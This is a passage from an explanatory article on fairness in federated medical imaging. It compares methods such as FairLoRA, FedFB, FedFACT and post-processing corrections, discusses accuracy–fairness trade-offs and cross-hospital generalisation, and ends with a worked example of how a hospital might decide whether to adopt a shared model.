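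$$\bar U = \sum_k \alpha_k U_k, \qquad \bar V = \sum_k \alpha_k V_k, \qquad \bar S_g = \sum_k \alpha_{k,g} S_{k,g}.$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ normally depend on how much data site $k$ has, and $\alpha_{k,g}$ are the corresponding weights for group $g$. A hospital with few Black patients can thus use singular values learned from Black patients elsewhere, and directions learned from everyone. (Averaging the three parts separately is not the same as averaging their product. If two sites have $U = V = 1$ and $U = V = 3$, with $S = 1$ at both, the average of the products is 5 but the product of the averages is 4.)

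On flat retinal images from the FairFedMed dataset, FairLoRA beat the next-best method by 3.1 points in overall AUC and 2.5 points in ES-AUC for race. Its EOD, for which lower is better, was less impressive. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Site | Method | Overall AUC | AUC, Black patients | AUC, White patients | ES-AUC | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | FedAvg | 74.6 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 23.5 |
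| Second | PromptFL | 72.6 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 68.0 | 15.0 |
| Second | FairLoRA | 80.2 | 72.7 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 19.8 |
| Third | FedAvg | 74.2 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 19.4 |
| Third | PromptFL | 74.7 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 9.7 |
| Third | FairLoRA | 78.7 | 71.0 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 28.0 |

Of the six methods, FairLoRA ranked first on ES-AUC but fourth on EOD at the second site, and second on ES-AUC but last on EOD at the third. Li and colleagues prefer ES-AUC because it covers all the groups and EOD is more sensitive. EOD is noisy here. If the Asian test patients were evenly spread, each site had only about 93. About half of them had glaucoma, so the margin of error on their true positive rate alone would be around 13 percentage points.

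But ES-AUC can also rise when one group's AUC falls. Compared with FedAvg, FairLoRA lowered the AUC for Black patients by 5.9 points at the second site and 2.3 points at the third. ES-AUC still rose because White patients, the largest group, gained 9.3 and 7.6 points. A hospital that required no group to be worse off than under FedAvg would have to reject FairLoRA for these images. On three-dimensional scans, however, all three racial groups gained at least 6 points at both sites.

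The high EOD may be partly a threshold problem, because group-specific parameters can shift one group's scores up or down.

In the test on chest X-rays from two real hospitals, both AUC and EOD were better with FairLoRA than with PromptFL at the MIMIC-CXR site. The AUC for Black patients rose from 70.9% to 82.3%, and the EOD for race fell from 21.1 to 6.4 points. AUC also rose for Asian and White patients. The test did not include FedAvg, which had done better than PromptFL for Black patients on the flat retinal images.

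Much of FairLoRA's advantage over PromptFL may come simply from adapting the image network. On the 2D retinal images, adding low-rank changes with no group-specific part improved overall AUC by 3% and ES-AUC by 6%. The group-specific version did better and trained more steadily.

FairLoRA can adapt to only one attribute at a time, so it can't adapt to combinations of race and sex. When a patient's group is unknown, it averages the groups' singular values, weighted by each group's share of the population. On the three-dimensional scans, using this average lowered overall AUC from 83.3% to 82.8% and ES-AUC from 74.0% to 72.3%. Li and colleagues did not train a fully separate federated model for each group, so their results don't show whether a few group-specific parameters are better than complete separation.

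## Narrowing the gap and counting the cost in accuracy

Hospitals that want one shared model, without separate parameters for each group, can narrow the performance gap between patient groups by reweighting the training data, changing the training objective or adjusting the finished model's predictions. Reported losses in accuracy range from less than half a percentage point to more than ten points. Few studies give results for each group, so it is often unclear whether the gap narrowed because the model improved for the worst-served patients or only because it got worse for others.

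### The trade-off frontier

Suppose a team is choosing among four models and tests them on equal numbers of sick women and sick men. All four have the same false positive rate.

| Model | Sick women found | Sick men found | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 90% | 84% | 12 points |
| B | 84% | 92% | 88% | 8 points |
| C | 85% | 89% | 87% | 4 points |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Model B has a higher average and a smaller gap than model A, so replacing A with B involves no trade-off between the two. Among the other three models, a smaller gap always comes with a lower average. These three, but not A, form the performance-fairness frontier, the set of models for which no available alternative improves one measure without worsening the other.

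A model on the frontier can still be a poor choice. Model D is there only because no other model has a gap of zero. It detects less disease in both sexes than B or C does, which makes it a case of levelling down.

With two groups, a little algebra shows who pays for a smaller gap. Let $M$ be the average performance, $G$ the gap, and $s$ the better-served group's share of the patients. The worse-served group's performance is then

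$$W = M - sG.$$

If a correction lowers the average by $c$ and the gap by $g$, the worse-served group gains only when $sg > c$. Moving from B to C lowers the average by 1 point and narrows the gap by 4, so women gain 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 point. Moving from C to D also narrows the gap by 4 points but lowers the average by 7, so women lose 5. The formula works only when the average and the gap are in the same measure. Most studies pair overall accuracy with a gap in error rates or positive predictions, so the formula can't be used to tell whether the worse-served group gained.

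The frontier also depends on the data and the training methods available. Zeng and colleagues calculated curves of accuracy against SPD for their three procedures, using two simulated sites. Centralised fair training had the best curve and the ensemble had the worst. The curves moved further apart as the mix of groups differed more between the sites. Narrowing a gap by the same amount can therefore reduce accuracy more under one training arrangement than under another.

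### Before training: reweighting the data

Chang and Shokri tested a reweighting method on their census income task. Before training starts, each combination of group $a$ and label $y$ gets a weight. The standard formula is

$$\text{weight}(a, y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)},$$

which gives more weight to combinations that are rarer than they would be if group and label were unrelated. With local reweighting, each site calculates the weights from its own data and sends nothing extra to the server. With global reweighting, the weights come from all the sites' data together, so the sites have to share their counts for each combination.

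| Training | Accuracy | Equalised odds difference, race | Equalised odds difference, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.785 | 0.514 | 0.198 |
| Reweighted by race, global | 0.783 | 0.353 | 0.204 |
| Reweighted by race, local | 0.783 | 0.367 | 0.196 |
| Reweighted by sex, global | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.044 |
| Reweighted by sex, local | 0.781 | 0.521 | 0.045 |

Reweighting by sex removed more than three quarters of the sex gap and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Local weights worked about as well as global ones, so the sites gained little by sharing their counts. With reweighting by sex, the race gap rose from 0.514 to 0.521, a change much smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.030). Chang and Shokri warn that correcting for sex may worsen the race gap, but the safer conclusion here is that it had no effect. Reweighting by race cut the race gap by only about 30%.

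The model performed better for women after reweighting by sex, but Chang and Shokri report that it performed worse for men as a result. Because women gained, this was not levelling down. All the sites also had to correct for the same attribute, although many states had a wide gap for one attribute and a narrow gap for the other.

The formula needs care in medicine. In the earlier screening example, 400 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger ones had the disease. A sick older patient would get a weight of 0.625 and a sick younger patient 2.5. After weighting, both groups appear to have a disease rate of 25%. This adjustment makes sense if the difference in the labels reflects discrimination, but if older people really are ill more often, the model may learn to miss more of their disease.

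### During training: moving weights and penalties

FedFB, Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. In its version for statistical parity, the sites minimise

$$\sum_a \left[\lambda_a L_{0,a} + \left(\frac{2n_a}{n} - \lambda_a\right) L_{1,a}\right],$$

where $n_a$ is the number of patients in group $a$. $L_{0,a}$ is the total loss on the group's healthy patients divided by $n_a$, and $L_{1,a}$ is the same for its sick patients. When $\lambda_a = n_a/n$, this is ordinary training. If the model flags one group more often than the reference group, the server raises that group's $\lambda_a$. False alarms in the group then count for more and missed cases for less, so the next round produces fewer positive predictions there.

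Each site sends its model parameters and, for each group, a number that summarises the site's contribution to the disparity. The server needs only the totals, which it can obtain through secure aggregation, a technique that reveals a sum without revealing the separate values. Another version of FedFB rounds each loss value to 10 bits to limit the information it could reveal.

Zeng and colleagues tested FedFB on the same four non-medical datasets as their other procedures. The gap here is the largest difference between one group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

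| Dataset | FedAvg: accuracy | Gap | FedFB: accuracy | Gap | Centralised fair training: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.886 | 0.406 | 0.725 | 0.051 | 0.726 | 0.028 |
| Adult (income) | 0.829 | 0.153 | 0.804 | 0.028 | 0.814 | 0.010 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.655 | 0.167 | 0.606 | 0.086 | 0.616 | 0.036 |
| Bank (marketing) | 0.898 | 0.026 | 0.883 | 0.000 | 0.883 | 0.000 |

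FedFB narrowed every gap but lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 16 points. Centralised fair training did at least as well on both the gap and accuracy for all four datasets.

The bank result, an accuracy of 0.883 with no gap, may not come from a useful model. In the standard version of that dataset, 88.3% of customers have the negative outcome, so a model that predicted that outcome for everybody would produce the same figures. Zeng and colleagues do not report error rates for each group, so the other rows don't show who gained either.

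Because SPD suits diagnosis poorly, hospitals would do better with the equal-opportunity version of FedFB.

A simpler option is to add a penalty for the gap to the training loss:

$$f(w) + \rho\, G(w).$$

With a larger $\rho$, training trades more average performance for a smaller gap, and training with several values traces part of the frontier. FlexFair, the method in *Achieving flexible fairness metrics in federated medical imaging* (2025), uses a penalty term that can represent equal accuracy, statistical parity or equal opportunity. Its tests covered skin disease diagnosis and the segmentation of polyps, retinal blood vessels and cervical cancer. The cervical cancer data came from 678 patients at four hospitals.

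The paper reports that FlexFair beat existing methods on both fairness and accuracy. If that holds when fairness means equal accuracy between two groups, the formula for $W$ implies that the worse-served group did better than under those methods. A smaller gap in positive predictions would not support the same conclusion.

Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, instead use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the least favourable mix of subpopulations within a chosen range rather than the average one. They tested it on four healthcare tasks and describe its accuracy as comparable with that of existing methods.

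### Balanced sampling and adversarial debiasing on chest X-rays

The clearest figures for each sex come from a study without federated training. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) used a public set of 26,684 X-rays to train a network to detect pneumonia. They tested it on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 positive and 250 negative cases for each sex, and averaged the predictions of five training runs.

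Their correction combines balanced sampling with adversarial debiasing. Balanced sampling fills every training batch with equal numbers of men with pneumonia, men without it, women with it and women without it. Adversarial debiasing adds a second output that tries to predict the patient's sex from the network's features. Training improves this output's predictions while also adjusting the shared features to make sex harder to predict, so that they carry less information about sex.

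| Measure | Men: before | After | Women: before | After | Gap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| True positive rate | 0.820 | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| False positive rate | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

The gaps in AUC and false positives shrank, but the gap in missed disease, measured by the equal opportunity difference (EOD), grew from 0.020 to 0.056. The equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the false-positive and missed-disease gaps, still improved from 0.073 to 0.056.

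The false positive gap narrowed mainly because false alarms among men rose from 55 to 63 in the test, while those among women fell from 73 to 69. The true positive gap widened because the corrected model found ten more cases in men but only one more in women. The immediate cause of both changes was that the corrected model flagged more men. The AUC gap narrowed mostly because the AUC for women rose.

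Women did slightly better on all three measures, while men had fewer missed cases but more false alarms. Among 1,000 men, 100 of them with pneumonia, these rates would mean 4 more cases found and 29 more false alarms. Among 1,000 women with the same prevalence, they would mean 14 fewer false alarms and almost no change in cases found. Haupt and colleagues say that whether this is acceptable depends on how the model is used. Missed cases matter more in triage, while false alarms matter more where each one leads to further scans or antibiotics.

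All these changes are small, and the study gives no confidence intervals for the changes in the gaps. Haupt and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. The AUC gap was 0.027 with balanced sampling alone, 0.003 with adversarial debiasing alone and 0.026 with both. They conclude that adversarial debiasing accounted for most of the narrowing. However, the 95% interval for its gap runs from −0.044 to 0.049, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

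Hospitals could use balanced sampling in federated training without disclosing anything extra, but only if each site has patients in all four categories. A hospital with no male pneumonia patients could not fill the quarter of its batch reserved for them.

### After training: changing predictions at each site

*A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* does not change federated training. The hospitals run FedAvg, and then each one corrects its own copy of the finished model. The server receives no information about patients' sex, age or race, and each hospital can choose its own fairness measure or make no correction.

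The framework offers two corrections. One retrains the network's final layer on local data, with a penalty for gaps in error rates between patient groups. The other randomly changes some of the model's yes-or-no answers, with probabilities that depend on the answer and the patient's group. Each site chooses the probabilities that equalise both error rates across groups with the smallest loss of accuracy on its own data.

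Suppose a model finds 90% of sick men and 80% of sick women, with a false positive rate of 10% for both, and a quarter of each group is sick. The correction that loses the least accuracy leaves the women's results alone. It picks men's results at random, changing 11.25% of the positives to negative and 1.25% of the negatives to positive. The model now finds 80% of sick men too, and no woman is better off. Two men with identical X-rays could also get different answers.

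In general, if a model is better than chance, random changes to its predictions can't raise any group's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its true positive and true negative rates. Such changes add no information about who is ill, so they can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The framework's tests used 73,669 NIH chest X-rays, with fluid around the lung as the diagnosis and sex as the attribute, and 15,766 heart traces (ECGs), with age over 60 as the attribute. Four simulated sites held the data. The table also includes FairFed, in which each site sends the server its local gap every round, and the server gives more weight to sites whose gap is close to the overall gap. In the table, "BA" is balanced accuracy, and "gap" is the equalised odds difference within each site, averaged over the sites.

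| Method | X-rays, very uneven sites: BA | Gap | X-rays, nearly even sites: BA | Gap | ECGs, very uneven sites: BA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.846 | 0.061 | 0.865 | 0.067 | 0.790 | 0.342 |
| FairFed | 0.840 | 0.031 | 0.865 | 0.024 | 0.780 | 0.308 |
| Random changes | 0.844 | 0.039 | 0.862 | 0.049 | 0.684 | 0.044 |
| Final-layer retraining | 0.850 | 0.037 | 0.864 | 0.061 | 0.803 | 0.299 |

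On the X-rays, every correction reduced accuracy only slightly, but the original gap was small. FairFed narrowed it most, to 0.024. If the sites were equal in size, each would have about 670 test X-rays with fluid. Even a model that found 85% of cases in both sexes would then show an average gap of about 0.02 by chance. FairFed's gap is therefore close to what chance alone would produce, and some of the other differences may also be due to chance.

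On the ECGs, the random changes removed 87% of a large gap but lowered balanced accuracy by nearly 11 points. Such changes can't raise either age group's balanced accuracy, so they narrowed the gap by levelling down. Retraining the final layer narrowed the gap much less but also raised balanced accuracy, so the FedAvg model was not on the frontier. Retraining without the fairness penalty might have raised accuracy just as much, but the study didn't test this. It also doesn't report error rates for each group.

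### FedFACT: limits within and across sites

As the earlier scanner example showed, a model can have no gap within any site but a large one overall. *FedFACT* limits both gaps. One set of correction terms controls the gap over all the sites, and the server updates it from the sites' contributions. Another set controls the gap within each site and stays at that site.

One version works during training and gives each combination of site, group and label its own penalties for different errors. Each site also blends the shared model with a local one. The other version works after training, keeping the model's probabilities but changing how each site turns them into decisions. With two possible answers, this amounts to a separate threshold for each group at each site. In this version, the sites share only their updates to the overall correction terms, but they need to know each patient's group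 to apply the right threshold.

A group threshold always gives the same answer for the same score within a group, unlike random changes. Lowering the threshold for the worse-served group also detects more disease in that group, but it causes more false alarms.

FedFACT's tests used no medical images. These are its results with limits on both kinds of gap, for predicting an attribute of celebrity photographs in CelebA and for the COMPAS data. Each gap is a difference in the rate of positive predictions, and the within-site figure is for the site with the widest gap.

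| Method | CelebA: accuracy | Overall gap | Widest within a site | COMPAS: accuracy | Overall gap | Widest within a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 89.1% | 0.144 | 0.131 | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| FedFB | 85.3% | 0.119 | 0.095 | 58.1% | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| FedFACT, during training | 86.2% | 0.038 | 0.047 | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| FedFACT, after training | 87.1% | 0.009 | 0.017 | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

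The after-training version was more accurate than the during-training version and had smaller gaps of both kinds. Part of its advantage may come from using each person's group when making the decision, which the during-training version does not do. Its accuracy was lower than FedAvg's by 2.1 points on CelebA and 2.4 points on COMPAS.

The limits can also be adjusted to trade fairness for accuracy. On COMPAS, relaxing both limits from 0 to 0.04 in the during-training version raised accuracy from 61.2% to 62.4% and widened the overall gap from 0.041 to 0.072. The measured gaps exceeded the limits because a model that meets a limit on its training data can exceed it on new people. A hospital with few patients in one group is likely to have the same problem.

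As with FedFB, the results do not show which group gained. A gap in positive predictions can close because the model flags one group more, the other less, or both.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

*FedFACT* describes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness as inherent, and in one sense it must be. A fairness limit only rules out some of the possible models, so it can't raise the highest achievable accuracy, and it lowers it if the most accurate model breaks the limit.

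How much this conflict matters for diagnosis depends on the fairness measure. As the screening example showed, forcing SPD to zero makes even a perfect classifier produce errors when disease rates differ between groups. But a perfect classifier has no gap in true or false positive rates, so for those measures the conflict arises only because real classifiers make mistakes. Better images or features could reduce it. The argument is also about average accuracy, so it doesn't show that accuracy must fall for the worst-served group.

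The opposing view is that most models in use are not the best possible, so a fairness correction, or just better training, can improve both accuracy and fairness. In Chang and Shokri's employment task, for example, pooling the data cut the race gap by about a third compared with site-only models and raised accuracy from 0.759 to 0.824, without any fairness method. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) offers some support. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps by age and sex were below 2%, and most models, including those with ordinary training, balanced performance and fairness well.

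The same study shows why this can't be assumed elsewhere. In a set of 6,800 eye images, the rate of missed retinopathy, a disease of the retina, differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. If disease is harder to see in one age group, better tuning may reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

Faulty test labels can also create an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Suppose doctors missed the disease in 20 of 100 sick women, so the test labels record those 20 as healthy. If a corrected model flags 15 of them, these correct detections would count as false alarms and lower the model's measured accuracy.

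Both views are right, but about different models. The theoretical limit applies to the best model the data allow, and a hospital rarely knows how far its own model is from that. It can check by tuning the ordinary model properly before adding a correction. If tuning alone raises accuracy and narrows the gap, the original model was short of that limit, and comparing the corrected model with it would have understated the accuracy lost to the correction.

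## Checking whether the result holds in hospitals

No published report appears to give results for separate patient groups from a federated imaging model in clinical use. Research on existing images suggests that a model with a small performance gap between patient groups at the hospitals that trained it can have a large one elsewhere. A hospital considering a shared model therefore needs to test it on its own patients and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

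### How close the evidence comes to patients

The weakest evidence comes from public data split among simulated hospitals, as in Fan and colleagues' study. *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* acknowledges that its split of a single MRI dataset leaves out differences between hospitals in scanners and labelling. Retrospective data from real hospitals, such as Alam and colleagues' X-rays from five clinics, include these differences. Only using a model in the clinic can show what happens when doctors act on its results.

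Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies published between 2020 and 2024. They report that five (13%) had real-world validation, but elsewhere they describe the same 13% as clinical deployment, so it is unclear how many of these models were used in patient care. They do not say how many of the other 33 studies used simulated hospitals and how many used data from real ones. The share across the field is probably lower than 13%, because the reviewers excluded 74 papers for lacking clinical validation.

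*Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) distinguishes simulated federations from real ones. Of the 68 studies it covers, 34 split datasets artificially, 32 kept each real site's data together but only simulated the federation, and six trained a model across separate institutions. A few studies fall into more than one category. Only 12 of the 68 tested the model on data from outside the federation.

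A model can be trained across real hospital networks without being used in clinical care. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a six-level scale on which real federation begins at Level 3, where institutions keep their data and share only model updates. A model could reach Level 3 without any doctor seeing its output. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, for example, linked several clinical centres but presents its work as a proof of concept.

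Few studies report subgroup results, even when they use real data. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, nine of which used real data from several sites. None of the 22 explicitly reported a formal subgroup or fairness analysis. Subgroup results are also scarce outside federated learning. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of fetal ultrasound. Only 11 compared groups of mothers, and none had decided in advance how large a gap between groups would be acceptable.

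### Does fairness carry over to a new hospital?

The largest test trained models at a single hospital, without federation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a hospital in Boston. (The skin and eye results in the previous section come from the 2024 journal version of this study.) The models covered four findings, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined) and six training methods, with various settings and seeds. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

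Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap on the other collections. For fluid around the lung and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. But the correlation was negative in five combinations and between 0 and 0.5 in three others. For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50.

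One example shows how a gap can appear. A model trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease. A false positive here means that the model called a sick patient healthy. At Stanford the rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points. On the Boston images the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. In general,

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{home}} + (\Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}}),$$

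where $G$ is women's error rate minus men's and $\Delta$ is the change in each group's error rate at the new hospital. Fairness methods applied during training can reduce $G_{\text{home}}$, but they don't control the term in brackets.

Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer should choose a model when only home data are available. Choosing models whose internal features revealed least about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing those with the smallest gaps at home, on average over 42 combinations of image collection, medical finding and patient grouping. Of the six training methods, adversarial debiasing, which removes such information, did best.

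The p-values make this result look more certain than it is. They go as low as 10<sup>−117</sup>, but with 42 results on each side, the test cannot give a value below about 10<sup>−24</sup>. The researchers probably applied it to their 1,000 bootstrap resamples instead. If so, more resamples would have made the p-values even smaller without adding evidence. CheXpert, which comes from Stanford, is the only outside collection that records race, so all the study's findings about race at a new hospital come from Stanford.

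Two papers complicate the advice to remove demographic information. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, adapted a pretrained network to eight findings on MIMIC-CXR. Features from its early layers contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. Early layers may be worse for diagnosis, but the result shows that having less demographic information doesn't guarantee a small gap. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing the information can itself create bias. Neither paper's chest X-ray experiments included a new hospital, so they do not overturn Yang and colleagues' findings at new hospitals.

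Training on data from many hospitals does not guarantee that a model will work well at new ones either. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten kinds of model to detect COVID-19 on pooled chest X-rays from 25 British hospital centres. They tested the models on images from Leeds, which they had kept out of training, and from Granada in Spain. The models did adequately on British patients but poorly on the Spanish images, and worked better for men than for women.

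### A hospital that joins after training

Suppose hospitals A to D from the earlier example have finished training their model and hospital E wants to use it. E is in the same position as the outside collections in these studies. Good overall results at A to D are some reason to expect good overall results at E, but equal results for men and women at A to D are little evidence of equal results at E.

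E could also contribute to further training. If it adds 1,000 images to the existing 10,000, FedAvg gives it a weight of 9%, so the model may adapt only slightly to its patients. The extra rounds would also change the model for A to D, which would have to check their subgroup results again.

### The nearest clinical evidence is not imaging

*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* used patient records from two real hospital centres and reported results by sex, race and age. The federated and centralised models showed similar patterns across the groups. Both had gaps, including significant differences between women and men in predicting sepsis at both centres. This is some evidence that federated and centralised training result in similar subgroup gaps, at least for patient records.

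The *FairFML* study has the most striking headline figure, an improvement in fairness of up to 65% over a centralised model. It used records of 7,425 cardiac arrests in North America to predict which patients would leave hospital with good brain function, and measured the gap between men and women. The 65% refers to the equalised odds difference, which fell from 0.123 to 0.044:

| Simulated sites | Gap: centralised | Site-only | FedAvg | FairFML | AUC: centralised | FairFML |
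|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, differing in race | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.044 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| Four, differing in age | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.062 | 0.868 | 0.863 |
| Six, differing in race | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 0.882 |
| Six, differing in age | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.059 | 0.890 | 0.875 |

The figures are averages over the sites. The FairFML columns are for the version that also adapts the shared model to each site.

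Federated training accounts for little of the improvement, because FedAvg alone had almost the same gap as the centralised model. *FairFML* adds a penalty when men and women with the same outcome get different scores. The researchers did not train a centralised model with that penalty, so the comparison shows that the penalty worked, but not whether it works better in a federation than on pooled data.

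The gaps are also hard to measure with so few patients. When the data was split across four sites, each site had only about 60 test patients with a good outcome, perhaps 24 of them women. Even if the model were equally likely to identify these patients in both sexes, at a rate of 85 to 95%, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.05 to 0.08. The paper also describes no separate validation data for choosing the method's settings, which could make its results look better than they would on new patients.

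### One threshold in Britain and Vietnam

In *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) pooled records from four British hospital groups and the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. Their models detected COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. The study compared hospitals rather than patient groups, and it used no images or federated training. It is still a useful warning for a small site, because the Vietnamese hospital supplied only 2.6% of the training data.

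The researchers set one threshold per model for all five sites, aiming to detect about 90% of cases. These are the results on test patients:

| Model | AUC: British sites | AUC: Vietnam | True positive rate: Vietnam | False positive rate: Vietnam | False positive rate: all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.859–0.909 | 0.836 | 98.9% | 84.1% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.853–0.901 | 0.723 | 97.1% | 83.0% | 23.9% |
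| Network with debiasing | 0.842–0.888 | 0.781 | 94.2% | 76.1% | 28.4% |

The models flagged nearly all the patients in Vietnam as having COVID-19. About 75% of them did, and a positive result from the ordinary network raised a patient's probability of having it only to 79%. XGBoost ranked these patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.836, so much of its error came from the threshold. Yang, Clifton and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each site.

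Debiasing in this study used reinforcement learning to reward equal performance across hospitals. It reduced false alarms in Vietnam but increased them overall. Since 99% of the test patients were British, the increase must have been in Britain. The debiased model also found slightly more cases overall (82.9%, up from 81.1%), so debiasing did not simply equalise performance by making it worse.

Vietnam's data posed other difficulties besides their small share of the total. The patients were in intensive care, often with other infections that resemble COVID-19, and staff measured temperature differently. Yang, Clifton and colleagues say that training a separate model at each site might be best for supporting one hospital's patients, but they did not train such a model for comparison.

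### What to check before adopting a shared model

A hospital should begin with a local test set of patients whose data were not used to train either the shared model or its own. For each subgroup, it needs the true and false positive rates, the AUC, and the numbers of sick and healthy patients. A small hospital may have so few sick patients in some groups that it can rule out only the largest gaps between groups. If doctors will see the score itself, the hospital should also check that it is calibrated, so that about 20% of patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' study, among models that predicted whether an X-ray was disease-free, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

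The hospital should then choose its own threshold, using local patients who were not in the test. This will help only if the model can tell the hospital's sick patients from its healthy ones. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* describes a case where it probably would not help. On CT scans from Berlin, the published rates imply that a FedAvg model flagged 31 of 32 patients, including all 10 without metastases. Its average precision over all thresholds was 0.677, about what random scores would achieve when 22 of 32 patients have the disease. The sample is tiny, but nothing in these figures suggests that another threshold would make the model useful.

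Comparison with the hospital's own site-only model matters because collaboration helps some sites much more than others, and a hospital whose own model already works well has less to gain. *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* trained a model on skin cancer slides from three German hospitals. AUC rose by 63% on the Munich slides and fell by up to 2% on those from Cologne and Bonn. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the Munich figure must have started at 0.61 or less, not far above guessing.

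### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Hospital E tests each model on 200 sick and 800 healthy patients of each sex. Before seeing the results, it decides to accept the shared model only if, for each sex, the model's true positive rate is at most 2 percentage points below that of E's own model and its false positive rate is at most 15%.

| Model | Sick women found | Healthy women flagged | Sick men found | Healthy men flagged | EOD |
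|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E's own model | 160 (80%) | 96 (12%) | 168 (84%) | 96 (12%) | 4 points |
| Shared model, threshold from A to D | 152 (76%) | 40 (5%) | 172 (86%) | 56 (7%) | 10 points |
| Shared model, E's threshold | 172 (86%) | 80 (10%) | 186 (93%) | 112 (14%) | 7 points |
| After an update, new threshold at E | 160 (80%) | 72 (9%) | 194 (97%) | 120 (15%) | 17 points |

With the threshold from hospitals A to D, the shared model fails because it finds eight fewer sick women than E's own model. It also produces far fewer false alarms, which suggests that the threshold is too high for E's patients. E therefore lowers the threshold until the shared model's overall false positive rate is 12%, the same as its own model's. The shared model then finds 12 more sick women and 18 more sick men than E's own model, with 16 more false alarms among men and 16 fewer among women.

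Hospital E accepts the model, even though its EOD is 7 points, compared with 4 for the hospital's own model. Rejecting it because of the wider gap would mean missing more disease in both sexes.

The hospital should also check whether the improvement for women could be due to chance. Suppose the shared model finds 21 sick women whom E's own model missed, and misses 9 whom E's model found. The improvement is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so a loss of more than 2 points is unlikely.

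### After adoption

Six months later, hospitals A to D release an update. E sets a new threshold, because the update may have shifted the scores, and repeats the test. The overall true positive rate has dropped only from 89.5% to 88.5%, but the rate for women has dropped from 86% to 80%. The update would still pass the original rule, since E's old model also detected 80% of sick women. E should therefore compare each update with the version in use. This update misses 12 more sick women than that version, so E keeps the earlier version while the hospitals look for the cause.

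Checks are also necessary between updates, because scanners and patients change even when the model does not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that was fair when its developer tested it may not stay fair in a new setting. They recommend continuously monitoring each group's results and patient outcomes.

Routine records can make a model look better than it is. Patients whom the model flags usually get further tests, while those it clears may not, so some of the disease it misses never enters the records. If the model misses disease more often in women than in men, the recorded gap between them will be too small. The hospital can correct for this by having radiologists reread a random sample of cleared images from each group, without seeing the model's result.
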